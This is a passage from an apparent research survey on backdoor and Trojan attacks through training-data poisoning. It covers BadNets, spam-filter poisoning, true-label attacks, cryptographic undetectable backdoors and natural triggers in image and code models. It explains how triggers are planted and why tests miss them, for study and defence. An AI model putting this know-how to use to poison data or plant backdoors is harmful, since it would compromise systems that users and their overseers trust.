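Feldman points out that memorising a wrong label may do harm if the example comes from a subpopulation with many other examples, from which the learner can infer the right label. This applies to the relabelled 7s if the model groups them with the ordinary 7s. If it groups images by the mark instead, the relabelled 7s belong to a subpopulation of 500 that all have the label "0", and the model can learn that label as it would any other. Feldman's subpopulations depend on the features the learner uses, so the mark can create a group that a person sorting the images by digit would not make.

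### Memorising an image and learning a rule

A Trojan needs a rule that works on new inputs, because an attacker gains little if the model answers "0" only for the 450 images it trained on. Feldman's memorisation value distinguishes learning such a rule from memorising individual images. If someone relabelled 450 random images as "0" without marking them, a network could fit them only one at a time. A network trained without one of them would give that image its original label, so the image's memorisation value would be close to 1, and the other 449 would have no common feature to carry over to new images. If all 450 carry the mark and the network has learned the rule, a network trained without one of them still labels that image "0", because it can learn the rule from the others. The memorisation value is then close to 0, and the network also labels new images with the mark "0".

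Memorisation and Trojans both need spare capacity, but a Trojan does not work by memorisation. A network that memorised each marked image separately would fit the training data perfectly and contain no Trojan. This is unlikely when there are hundreds of marked images, because networks tend to learn simple features, and a single feature, the mark, is enough to fit them all.

Memorising is harder to distinguish from learning a pattern when there is only one example. Yang and colleagues describe a case reported by Leino and Fredrikson, in which the training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier became more likely to answer "Tony Blair" for any picture with a pink background. It had learned the photograph partly through its background, which then worked as a weak rule for other pictures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*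 (2025) argues that memorised examples can be useful in a similar way when a new input combines features from several rare examples.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that a network trained first on random labels could sometimes learn a new task better afterwards. Its weights had aligned with the main directions in which the images vary, so it carried over general information about images rather than the random labels. In other settings, the first round of training did harm.

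Networks may keep the marked images as a separate group under a shared label. By the end of long training, a network usually gives all images of a class nearly the same internal features. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. For German traffic signs, the value was 0.16 in a clean network, 1.35 with 5% of the data poisoned and 5.06 with 20%. The greater spread would fit a separate group, although the measure does not identify which images cause it. There was no clear difference on CIFAR-10 and little on CIFAR-100.

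### Excess capacity

A hidden rule also has to leave the network's answers on ordinary inputs unchanged. If the top left pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every ordinary image, a linear classifier always multiplies that pixel's weight by zero, so the weight can take any value without changing an answer. When a mark lights up the pixel, a large enough weight can determine the answer.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) generalises this idea as "memorization capacity". The definition uses groups of inputs that practically never occur in ordinary data. The memorization capacity is the largest number of separate groups that the available classifiers can label in every possible combination while still labelling ordinary data correctly. If the data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least $d-s$. The black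 pixel is one unused dimension, so the capacity in that example is at least 1.

Their main result is that if the capacity is at least 1, counting only groups that a permitted trigger can produce, some attack succeeds on as large a share of triggered inputs as the attacker wants while leaving ordinary accuracy high. If the capacity is zero, no attack can do this. The capacity is zero, for example, for certain linear classifiers whose data fill a convex region, because any change to their answers outside that region also changes some answers inside it.

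The proof assumes that there are two classes, neither of them very rare, and that a classifier available to the learner makes no mistakes. It also assumes that the trigger doesn't change an input's correct label and that the learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. These are strong assumptions. The second half of the result also doesn't rule out an attack that loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

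Feldman uses "memorization" for fitting real examples from rare groups, which a model has to do to be accurate. Manoj and Blum use it for fitting data with the capacity left over after a model has learned its task. Feldman's argument suggests that shrinking a model to remove this spare capacity, as a defence, may also reduce its accuracy on rare groups.

Their theorem supports the claim that the number of marked examples matters more than their share. A sufficient number is of the order of

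$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear, so the poisoned share can be as small as one likes if the dataset is large enough.

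The bound is far too loose for deep networks. A network that can fit random labels for 50,000 images probably has a VC dimension of at least about 50,000, so by the formula an attacker would need tens of thousands of marked images instead of 500. Manoj and Blum note that VC arguments do not explain how deep networks perform on new data. Their learner can also choose any of the classifiers that fit equally well, whereas gradient descent favours the one that uses the mark.

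### How a trigger detector grows

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) adds feature learning to the theory. The data are two classes of points with bell-shaped noise. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength $\alpha$, and relabels them as the other class. The model is a linear classifier plus one unit that squares its input.

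Without the unit, training gives the trigger a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha$, since both more poisoned examples and a stronger trigger increase the slope. A new input with the trigger multiplies this weight by $\alpha$, so the effect on the answer is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squaring unit's response to the trigger is about $\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha$. Training therefore gives the unit a coefficient proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and its effect on a new input with the trigger is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. On clean data the coefficient is zero, so the unit learns to detect the trigger only from the poisoned examples.

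If the share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect, but the model with the detector needs one only 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on inputs without the trigger falls very little, because the loss is proportional to $\pi^2$. The ability to learn new features, which makes deep networks useful, also makes this attack easier.

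This result conflicts with the calculation in bits, because at a fixed trigger strength the share of poisoned examples matters, not their number. The difference probably comes from noise. In the image example, ordinary images never contained the mark, so nothing opposed its weight. In the theory, noise gives every ordinary point a little of the trigger by chance, so a weight on the trigger causes small errors on all of them, and these add up as the clean dataset grows. Seddik and Seddik offer their result as an explanation for the finding that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, but in their formulas a constant number is enough only if the trigger gets stronger as the dataset grows.

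They also simplify the learning. In the main theorem, the squaring unit points at the trigger from the start. When they let gradient descent find the direction, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They tested the formulas on artificial points with the same means and spread as image datasets, not on the images themselves. But in a separate comparison that included networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every share than networks whose features stayed fixed.

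A stronger trigger during training does not always help the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) varied the trigger's strength in the training data but kept it fixed at test time. Suppose the mark must add 10 points to the score for the model to fit the relabelled examples. A mark of size 1 in training needs a weight of 10, but a mark of size 5 needs a weight of only 2. Once the model fits the marked examples, their error disappears and the weight stops growing. After training with size 5, a mark of size 1 in a test image therefore adds only 2 points, which may not override the image's content.

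Flynn and colleagues proved that in linear models with a fixed share of poisoned data, the weight on the trigger peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines. Attack success peaked in the same way in ResNet-18, a standard deep network, when they poisoned 5% of the data from two CIFAR-10 classes. Seddik and Seddik found no such decline because they used the same trigger strength in training and testing.

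A network can also learn a pattern from very few examples if the pattern is strong enough. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in linear models and networks with ReLU units. The attacker does not need to see the training data, but must know its size, limits on the inputs and details of the model and its training. In their bound for linear classifiers, the pattern strength that guarantees success grows with the number of clean examples. The poisoned example may therefore look nothing like ordinary data, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter for unusual inputs would remove it.

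## Trojans: patterns planted on purpose

A network that has learned a mark contains a Trojan only if the mark changes its answers on new inputs and its answers on inputs without the mark stay the same. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues turn these two requirements into a definition in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). The attacker starts with a clean training set $S$ and a budget $\alpha$, the largest share of $S$ he may alter. He splits $S$ into a part to poison, $S_P$, and a part to leave alone, $S_C$. He also chooses a trigger function $\tau$, which alters examples systematically, for instance by adding a pattern to the image and changing the label. He then replaces $S_P$ with the altered examples $P = \tau(S_P)$.

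The definition measures a model trained on $S$ by its average score on a set of new examples $S'$:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(S \to S') = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{z \in S'} f(z; S)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues let $f$ be the margin by which the model favours the label of $z$. It is simpler to let $f$ be 1 if the model gives that label and 0 if it doesn't, so that Perf is the accuracy. The attack succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S'))\ \text{is large} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to S') \approx \mathrm{Perf}(S \to S')$$

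They call the first condition effectiveness and the second imperceptibility. Imperceptibility here refers to the model's ordinary performance, not to whether a person can see the trigger.

In the road sign example, let $S$ be 1,000 photographs without stickers. A budget of 1% lets the attacker alter ten of them. He picks ten stop signs as $S_P$, and $\tau$ pastes a yellow square on each and changes its label to "speed limit". The test uses 200 new photographs of stop signs as $S'$. In $\tau(S')$, the same 200 signs have the square and the label "speed limit", so the mistake the attacker wants counts as a correct answer. If the model makes that mistake 180 times, the attack success rate is 90%. If it also recognises 178 of the 200 signs without the square, and a model trained on the unaltered $S$ recognises 180, the second condition holds.

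The sign "≈" doesn't specify how much loss is too much, and an average can hide a large loss in one class. Gu and colleagues tried two other triggers besides the yellow square. With a small picture of a flower, the network classified 93.7% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and its average clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly above the honest network's 90.0%. With a picture of a bomb, it misclassified 94.2% of marked stop signs this way and its average clean accuracy fell to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes a software package for producing Trojaned models in bulk, which also reports accuracy on unmarked examples of the classes that the attacker marked. In the bomb experiment, accuracy on unmarked stop signs fell by only 1.3 points, so this measure would not have shown the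 loss on speed-limit signs either.

### Poisoned spam filters

Researchers were poisoning training data years before deep networks became common. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, attacked a naive Bayes spam filter, which has no layers and does not use gradient descent. It counts how often each word $t$ occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and computes

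$$P(\text{spam} \mid t) = \frac{P(t \mid \text{spam})\,P(\text{spam})}{P(t \mid \text{spam})\,P(\text{spam}) + P(t \mid \text{legitimate})\,P(\text{legitimate})}$$

It then combines these probabilities for all the words in a message. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that the word "river" occurs in 1% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages. Then $P(\text{spam} \mid \text{river})$ is 33%, so the word is weak evidence that a message is legitimate. Suppose spammers then add 100 words to every message, drawn at random from a list of 1,000 common words that includes "river". The word now occurs in about 10% of spam, and the probability rises to 84%. Every label in the training data is still correct, because the poisoned messages really are spam.

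Stern and colleagues ran this attack on a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter's precision, the share of messages it marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. By these figures, it rejected about 235 legitimate messages, up from about 87. It also caught all the spam, up from 99.6%, so the attack does not help any single message get through. A spammer gains only if users lose patience with the filter and switch it off. Stern and colleagues thought the attack would be hard to carry out in practice, because most of the big spammers would have to cooperate and each could do better by leaving the words out.

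Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, found that one attacker could make a spam filter useless. They assumed an organisation that regularly retrains a shared filter on the mail it receives, so that anyone who can send it mail can add to the training data. When 101 attack messages were added to 10,000 ordinary ones, the filter, SpamBayes, misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from it. The attack messages were about 1% of the total but a much larger share of the words, because each contained tens of thousands. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together.

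A second attack in the same paper comes closer to a Trojan. A contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. The filter learns to treat these names as signs of spam and rejects the bid. With 300 such messages, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases. The names act as a trigger, but the rival supplies them by writing the bid. And the attacker can only make the filter reject mail, because his own messages always get the label "spam".

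The practical importance of these attacks was doubtful at the time. Mason (2008), who had proposed the 2004 attack with two others, wrote in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he had not seen spammers use such attacks. The experiments matter here because a filter that only counts words has the same weakness as a deep network. The weakness comes from learning by association, and a preference for simple features or a large capacity to memorise can at most make it worse.

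### What the BadNets network learned

The attacker trains the network to give the same wrong answer for every stop sign with the yellow square. In experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues also tried a harder rule. They trained the network to read any digit with a bright mark in the corner as the next digit, so that it would read a marked 3 as a 4.

A mark can't produce this rule by adding fixed amounts to the class scores. Let the mark add $v_j$ to the score for digit $j$, and suppose that on an unmarked image of digit $i$ the right answer leads the next digit by $m_i > 0$. The mark changes the answer to $i+1$ only if

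$$v_{i+1} - v_i > m_i$$

If a marked 9 becomes a 0, the inequality must hold for all ten digits. Adding the ten inequalities gives zero on the left, since every $v$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and a positive number on the right. This is impossible, so the network has to combine the mark with the digit instead of simply adding evidence for one class.

Gu and colleagues compared this to running two networks, one for ordinary images and one that gives the shifted labels, with a third that detects the mark and chooses between them. They found that a single network of the usual design could learn to do all three jobs. Its error on marked images, measured against the attacker's labels, was 0.56%. Its error on ordinary images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the Trojan. Some of the filters in its first layer appeared to respond only to the mark.

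In the road-sign network they found no such filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when a sticker was present. So in both cases training had built a detector for the trigger, as Seddik and Seddik's theory would suggest.

Putting a sticker over part of a sign does some harm by itself, but nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from the poisoned training data. In a control test, a network trained without poisoned data classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly and 82.0% of stickered ones. A network trained to give a random wrong answer whenever the yellow square appeared classified 1.3% of stickered signs correctly.

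### Why ordinary tests miss a Trojan

A test on ordinary inputs can reveal a Trojan only if some of them contain the trigger. Suppose one road-sign photograph in a million has a yellow square in the right place. A test set of 10,000 photographs then has a 1% chance of containing one. If it does, a network with 90% accuracy still gets about 1,000 photographs wrong, and the Trojan accounts for only one of those mistakes. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) point out in *Neural Trojans* that Trojans are harder to find in neural networks, which are expected to make some mistakes, than in computer chips, where any wrong output is suspicious.

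Liu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of two distributions. The buyer knows the legitimate distribution, such as the faces of people who may enter a building, and draws the test images from it. The attacker draws the triggers from another distribution, such as photographs of a spy. If the triggers came from the legitimate distribution, testing would find them and they would lower the measured accuracy. An attacker therefore has reason to choose a rare pattern, and ordinary training data do little to determine how a network responds to one.

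The buyer could add patterns to the test images and check whether the network's answers change. A three-by-three block of black or white pixels has 512 possible patterns and 900 possible positions in a 32-by-32 image, so a computer could try all 460,800 triggers. But a trigger can also be a coloured shape of any size, a colour filter over the whole picture or a sentence in a film review, and no list covers all of these.

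### False labels

When a marked image has a false label, the network's error on it stays high until the mark overrides the image's content, as with the relabelled 7s. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, point out that false labels make a mark easier to plant but also easier to discover.

A person who looks through the training set and finds a stop sign labelled "speed limit" will notice the wrong label, even if the sticker means nothing to her. In the town with the inventory stickers, every label was true, so there was no such error to find.

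### True labels

In *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018) set the blue value of the same pixel to zero in every training image of one class, such as airplanes, and left all the labels correct. They then made the same change to test images of another class. They tried this with six networks on two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives the share of images from the second class that each network got wrong.

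| Network | CIFAR-10, original training data | CIFAR-10, altered | SVHN, original training data | SVHN, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-18, adapted to small images | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

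These numbers include every wrong answer, not only the one the attacker wanted, so they are not quite attack success rates. Still, they contrast sharply with the results of Turner and colleagues, who also marked images with true labels but had little success even at 25% poisoning. The results differ because Alberti and colleagues marked the whole class. The pixel then predicts "airplane" perfectly, which deliberately causes gradient starvation, so the network learns too little about the airplanes themselves.

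Because the network relied on the pixel, it often failed to recognise airplanes without it. Alberti and colleagues made this failure one of their three criteria, as proof that the pixel caused the effect, but they acknowledge that a real attacker would not want it. It also means that the attack fails the second condition of Khaddaj and colleagues' definition, since the network performs worse on ordinary airplanes. The engineers might still not notice. Alberti and colleagues altered the validation images as well as the training images, as would happen if both came from the same tampered download, and validation accuracy looked normal. An unaltered set of photographs would have exposed the problem, just as a second town without stickers would expose the accident.

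Barni and colleagues wanted a mark that would make a network choose the target class, while the network could still recognize that class without it. They added a faint pattern to only some of the target class's images, so that the network had to learn the real features from the rest. If too few images are marked, the network doesn't learn the pattern, and if too many are, it learns too little about the real features, as happened with the airplanes. They trained networks on handwritten digits with 30% of the images of one digit marked. The networks classified 49% to 73% of marked images of other digits as the target, depending on the digit. The range rose to 77% to 88% when the pattern was twice as strong in the test images as in training. The networks still classified more than 97% of unmarked digits correctly.

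The attack worked less often when fewer images were marked. With 20% of the class marked, it worked on 77% of images for one target digit and 23% for another, and below 20% it weakened quickly. Barni and colleagues conclude that an attack with true labels needs a much larger share of marked images than one with false labels, which they say needs 1 to 4%. But their own percentages refer to one digit out of ten, so 20% of the class is only about 2% of the dataset. If the 1 to 4% refers to the whole dataset, the two attacks need similar numbers of images, and the main drawback of true labels is that the attack is less reliable.

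The attack was weaker on German traffic signs. The pattern often had to be much stronger in the test images to change the answer when a fifth of the target class was marked, and marking more of the class hardly helped. Speed-limit signs were the easiest to turn into a different speed limit, presumably because the pattern has less content to override when the two signs look alike.

These attacks can be compared with the accident by the share of the target class that carries the mark. Barni and colleagues marked 20 to 40% of the class, and Alberti and colleagues marked all of it. In the town, 80% of the class had stickers, so the roads department unintentionally marked a larger share than a careful attacker would. Whether the sticker then determines how the network classifies a stop sign depends on the remaining signs and on how easily the network can detect their shapes. A pattern that comes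 to determine the classification without anyone planting it is called a natural backdoor.

### What makes planting fail

*Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) provides 3,460 networks for testing Trojan detectors. The networks were trained on three sets of small images, and about half contain Trojans. The Trojans use 47 trigger patterns, several colour filters and three kinds of label mapping. In many-to-one mapping, every marked image gets the same wrong label. In many-to-many mapping, each class has its own wrong label; for example, each digit is labelled as the next one. The third kind mixes the two and leaves some marked images with their true labels.

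A larger trigger made many-to-one attacks more successful, as one would expect of a more prominent feature, but it made many-to-many and mixed attacks less successful. In those attacks the network has to use both the trigger and the object to work out the answer, and a large trigger in a random position covers more of the object. This fits the inequality above, since only a trigger that always pushes towards one class can work without regard to the content.

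Edraki and colleagues settled on poisoning 15 to 20% of the training data, because the networks did poorly on clean images at 50% and the triggers became less reliable below 10%. That is far more than the 1% that Khaddaj and colleagues give as typical. Several differences could explain the gap. A many-to-many rule has more parts to learn than a single wrong label, so each part gets fewer examples. Edraki and colleagues also moved the trigger around and added noise to the images, which makes the trigger harder to learn than a square that never moves. Triggers may still work below 10%, since that is only where their success starts to decline.

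Their collection can't show how often planting fails, because they discarded any Trojaned network whose clean accuracy was not close to that of a clean one. They give a 2% difference as an example of too much. The remaining networks therefore match the clean ones in accuracy partly because of this selection. Karra and colleagues trained a large set of digit classifiers with their software and found that batch size, the kind of trigger and the poisoning rate all affect whether planting a Trojan succeeds. Li and colleagues had found that batch size also affects how much a network relies on colour in coloured digits, even without an attack.

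Some triggers never reach the part of the network that could learn them. Alberti and colleagues note that JPEG compression may erase a change to a single pixel and that smoothing the images removes it. They add that average pooling, which some networks use to replace neighbouring values with their mean, would do the same. In rough trials on larger images, they seemed to need to change more than one pixel.

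Later training can also weaken a Trojan, by varying amounts. Liu and colleagues continued training a Trojaned digit classifier on legitimate images, and the share of triggers that worked fell from over 99% to under 6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. Gu and colleagues retrained their Trojaned American road-sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, whereas a network retrained from a Trojan-free one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The original mislabelling rule no longer applied, because the Swedish signs had different classes, but the trigger still caused errors. So much of the Trojan probably survived because Gu and colleagues retrained only the last layers and kept the convolutional ones, which contain the neurons that detect the trigger.

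### Attacks that plant no trigger

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that is already in the network. Evtimov and others, for example, also used stickers to attack stop-sign recognition, but the network was honestly trained, so they had to design the stickers to suit it. A Trojan attacker chooses the sticker first, and training fits the network to it, so an ordinary Post-it note will do. Gu and colleagues expect Trojans to remain a threat even if someone solves the problem of adversarial examples, because classifiers are meant to treat inputs with a particular property differently.

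Spam research used the word "poisoning" both for getting particular messages past a filter and for spoiling the filter itself. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment of the first kind, in which the sender tried 10,000 messages on a single user and learned which added words got spam through. The attack by Stern and colleagues was of the second kind.

Poisoning meant only to lower accuracy, as theirs was, changes the model but has no trigger, and the harm appears on ordinary inputs, where a test can find it. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a jointly trained network in which poisoning 10% of the data made the network misclassify one class 99% of the time. They doubt that anyone would use such a network, because its poor performance would be visible on a validation set. A Trojan must avoid this kind of damage, so its definition requires the network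 to behave normally on ordinary inputs as well as misbehave when the trigger is present.

### Who can alter the training data

Anyone with an email account can add examples to the training data of a spam filter that learns from incoming mail, and people who post pictures online can add to image collections taken from the web. Karra and colleagues observe that modern datasets can contain a billion examples from a crowd of contributors, too many for anyone to clean or monitor. Khaddaj and colleagues cite evidence that about 100 poisoned examples are enough for an effective attack on web-scale data, which would be one in ten million for a dataset of that size. Alberti and colleagues worried about someone who publishes a useful dataset, since that person can alter all of it.

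An attacker who can add examples to a dataset can't always choose their labels. The sender of a spam message can choose every word in it but can't make the recipient file it as legitimate. If paid workers label the photographs, an outsider can contribute marked pictures of speed-limit signs but can't get a stop sign labeled as a speed limit, so he is limited to true-label poisoning, which is less successful. If the dataset uses the captions that people write for their own pictures, the person who posts a picture controls both the image and its label. The danger from an outsider therefore depends on who writes the labels as well as how many examples he can add.

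A company that trains the network for a customer, or offers a finished one for download, doesn't need to rely on the data, because it can also edit the network's weights directly. In the Swedish experiment, Gu and colleagues used poisoned data to produce neurons that detected the trigger, then strengthened those neurons by hand. This lowered accuracy on marked signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean ones from 74.9% to 68.3%.

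*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how to plant backdoors without poisoned data. The first method adds a backdoor to any finished classifier using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. The key holder can then change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. For example, a bank might outsource its loan classifier to a dishonest company, which then sells applicants the small changes to their forms that guarantee approval. Someone who lacks the key and can only submit inputs could not feasibly find one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover someone who can read the classifier's code.

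Their second method gives a stronger guarantee for simpler models. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers. The dishonest company runs such a method faithfully on the bank's data but chooses the "random" numbers itself. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program could tell the resulting model from an honest one, even given its weights and all the training data. The proofs cover a method called Random Fourier Features and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They leave open whether the same is possible for the usual ways of training deep networks.

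In both methods the altered input is an adversarial example as well as a trigger, so the two attacks differ in whether somebody planted the weakness. Learned bias explains neither backdoor, because the first adds a signature check to a model that has finished learning, and the second comes from the choice of random numbers rather than from any pattern in the examples. A network that never used a spurious feature could still contain the signature check. The tendency to learn whatever predicts the label explains Trojans planted by people who can reach only the training data, while someone who trains the model can exploit that tendency or use other methods.

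## Natural backdoors, and whether a trigger differs from any other feature

The attackers described so far each changed the training data, the weights or the random numbers at the start of training. But an attacker can also leave all of these alone and look for a pattern that already works as a trigger. In an example from Khaddaj and colleagues, adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which adding antlers to pictures of things other than deer made networks more likely to output "deer".

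The tennis ball and the antlers are both natural backdoors, patterns that work like triggers although nobody planted them. The tennis ball is debatable, because the altered photograph does contain a tennis ball and the classifier can give only one answer. The antlers are a clearer case, because a frog with antlers is still a frog.

A natural backdoor can be a relevant feature, unlike the yellow sticker. Antlers are useful for recognizing deer, but the network makes mistakes because it relies on them so heavily that they outweigh the animal's other features.

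### Triggers in downloaded models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor without referring to how it arose. Let $g$ be a fixed way of altering an input, such as adding a certain patch, let $f$ be the model, and let $f^{(h)}$ stand for the answers a person would give. The model has a backdoor if it classifies ordinary inputs well and if some $g$ satisfies

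$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(g(x)), y_t)] \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[L(f^{(h)}(g(x)), f^{(h)}(x))] \le \gamma$$

for small $\tau$ and $\gamma$. The first inequality means that the same alteration pushes most inputs to the target label $y_t$, which rules out adversarial examples that need a new alteration for each picture. The second means that a person would not change their answer. Nobody can compute $f^{(h)}$, so in practice Tao and colleagues limited how far $g$ could move an input, for instance by counting the pixels it changed.

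Researchers downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 for images, 14 for text and two for analysing computer programs. They used a search program to find alterations that worked as triggers on a small sample of inputs, and accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than planted triggers of the same kind. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. The comparable planted trigger covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the answer from positive to negative for 90% of the test reviews, perhaps because people mention the website Rotten Tomatoes mostly when a film has done badly there.

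The success rate depended on the kind of alteration. The table gives averages over 20 CIFAR-10 models, using each model's best result among five or six target classes.

| Alteration | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Replacing half of the picture with half of another | 99.95% |
| Faint changes across the whole picture | 95.53% |
| A change of style, such as sunrise colours | 89.78% |
| A small fixed patch | 88.31% |
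| A photo filter | 67.99% |
| Slight warping | 31.50% |

The top row is weak evidence because a picture that is half car and half airplane has no obvious right answer, so it hardly meets the condition that a person would still say "car". The bottom row is more informative. Tao and colleagues explain the low rate by saying that such warping doesn't occur in real pictures. If that is true, a network has had no chance to associate it with a class.

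To test whether the data were the cause, they searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tried them on five others trained on the same images. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, although one kind worked only about half the time on some networks. Changing the network design or the training procedure mattered less. These results suggest that the networks had learned the same patterns from the data, much as Ilyas and colleagues argued for adversarial examples. But all eight networks were convolutional, so the weakness could still come from their shared design.

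A tennis ball could turn up in a photograph by chance, but a patch that a computer has adjusted pixel by pixel might never occur outside the experiment. If it never does, it resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small alteration that fools a network on most inputs. Tao and colleagues distinguish such patches from these perturbations by scope, since the usual perturbation has no chosen target and changes each pixel only slightly. This distinction does not establish how many of the 315 triggers correspond to anything in the training pictures.

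### Variable names that act as triggers

Program code makes it easier to trace a trigger back to the data, because researchers can count how often each word occurs. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for natural backdoors in language models that read code. Programmers can name a variable almost anything without changing what the program does, so by the causal test the name is spurious for most tasks, but it still affected the models. When Chen and colleagues searched for "Read credentials from file" with the model CodeBERT, an insecure piece of code with a secret key written into it ranked sixth. After they renamed one of its variables from "path" to "filename", it ranked second.

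Results varied widely across the 44 combinations of model, task and target tested. When the task was to decide whether code is defective, natural triggers changed up to 73.8% of UniXcoder's answers but at most 9.9% of CodeT5's. Planted triggers succeeded close to 100% of the time on all the models tested. On two larger models that summarise code, natural triggers had average success rates of only 5.4% and 7.1%. These larger models had about a billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the coding systems of 2026.

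To look for the cause, Chen and colleagues worked out what share of each word's occurrences came with the target, and expressed this as a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x_t$ is the share for the word $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all words. They treated a word as skewed if its score was above 3. The word "filename" scored 6.5 when the target was a search containing "file", and "data" scored 17.8 when the target was a search containing "data". Every trigger they checked this way contained at least one skewed word.

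They then removed words from the triggers one at a time. One trigger for the "file" search joined five words, including "filename", into a single variable name, and it put code on average 31.0% of the way down the list of results. Without "filename", the code dropped to an average of 40.9% of the way down. Removing words that weren't skewed generally made little difference. This is good evidence that the skewed words help cause the effect, but they are not enough, because a trigger made of the five most skewed words did only slightly better than one made of five random words.

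Calling this dataset bias can also be misleading. Code that handles files often contains the word "filename" for a good reason, so a search engine that uses the word will usually be right. Similarly, "great" in a film review is good evidence that the reviewer liked the film, unless it is sarcastic. The training settings seem to matter less than the data. Chen and colleagues retrained CodeBERT after changing seven settings in turn, such as the learning rate and batch size, and a natural trigger for the defect task kept working about 40% of the time.

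### The argument that a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj and colleagues draw a general conclusion from cases like these. They start by defining a feature as any function $\phi$ that maps an input to 1 or 0. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "contains a red square in the corner". Every trigger is therefore a feature, because some function returns 1 exactly when the trigger is present. This is true by definition, so it doesn't establish whether triggers are unusual features.

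The next premise is that features found in ordinary pictures can also act as triggers. The tennis ball and the antlers support it. Khaddaj and colleagues also created a case between an accident and an obvious attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added hats to pictures of other things. A cat in a hat is rare but plausible, and its label is correct, so it is hard to say why a program that searches for poisoned data should flag it.

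They conclude from this that no detector can succeed without assumptions about the data or the attack. For comparison, suppose someone replaces 10 out of 1,000 measurements of adult height with false ones. If we know that heights follow a bell curve around 170 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a value of 250 cm stands out. Statisticians have good methods for such problems, but they rely on knowing roughly what clean data look like, and nobody has a comparable description of all clean photographs.

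The argument relies mostly on examples, but its conclusion is certain in the case of the town with the inventory stickers, because a saboteur using true labels could produce exactly the same files. A detector that sees only the files must give the same result for the innocent dataset and the sabotaged one, so it is wrong about one of them. Inspecting a network trained on the files would not help either.

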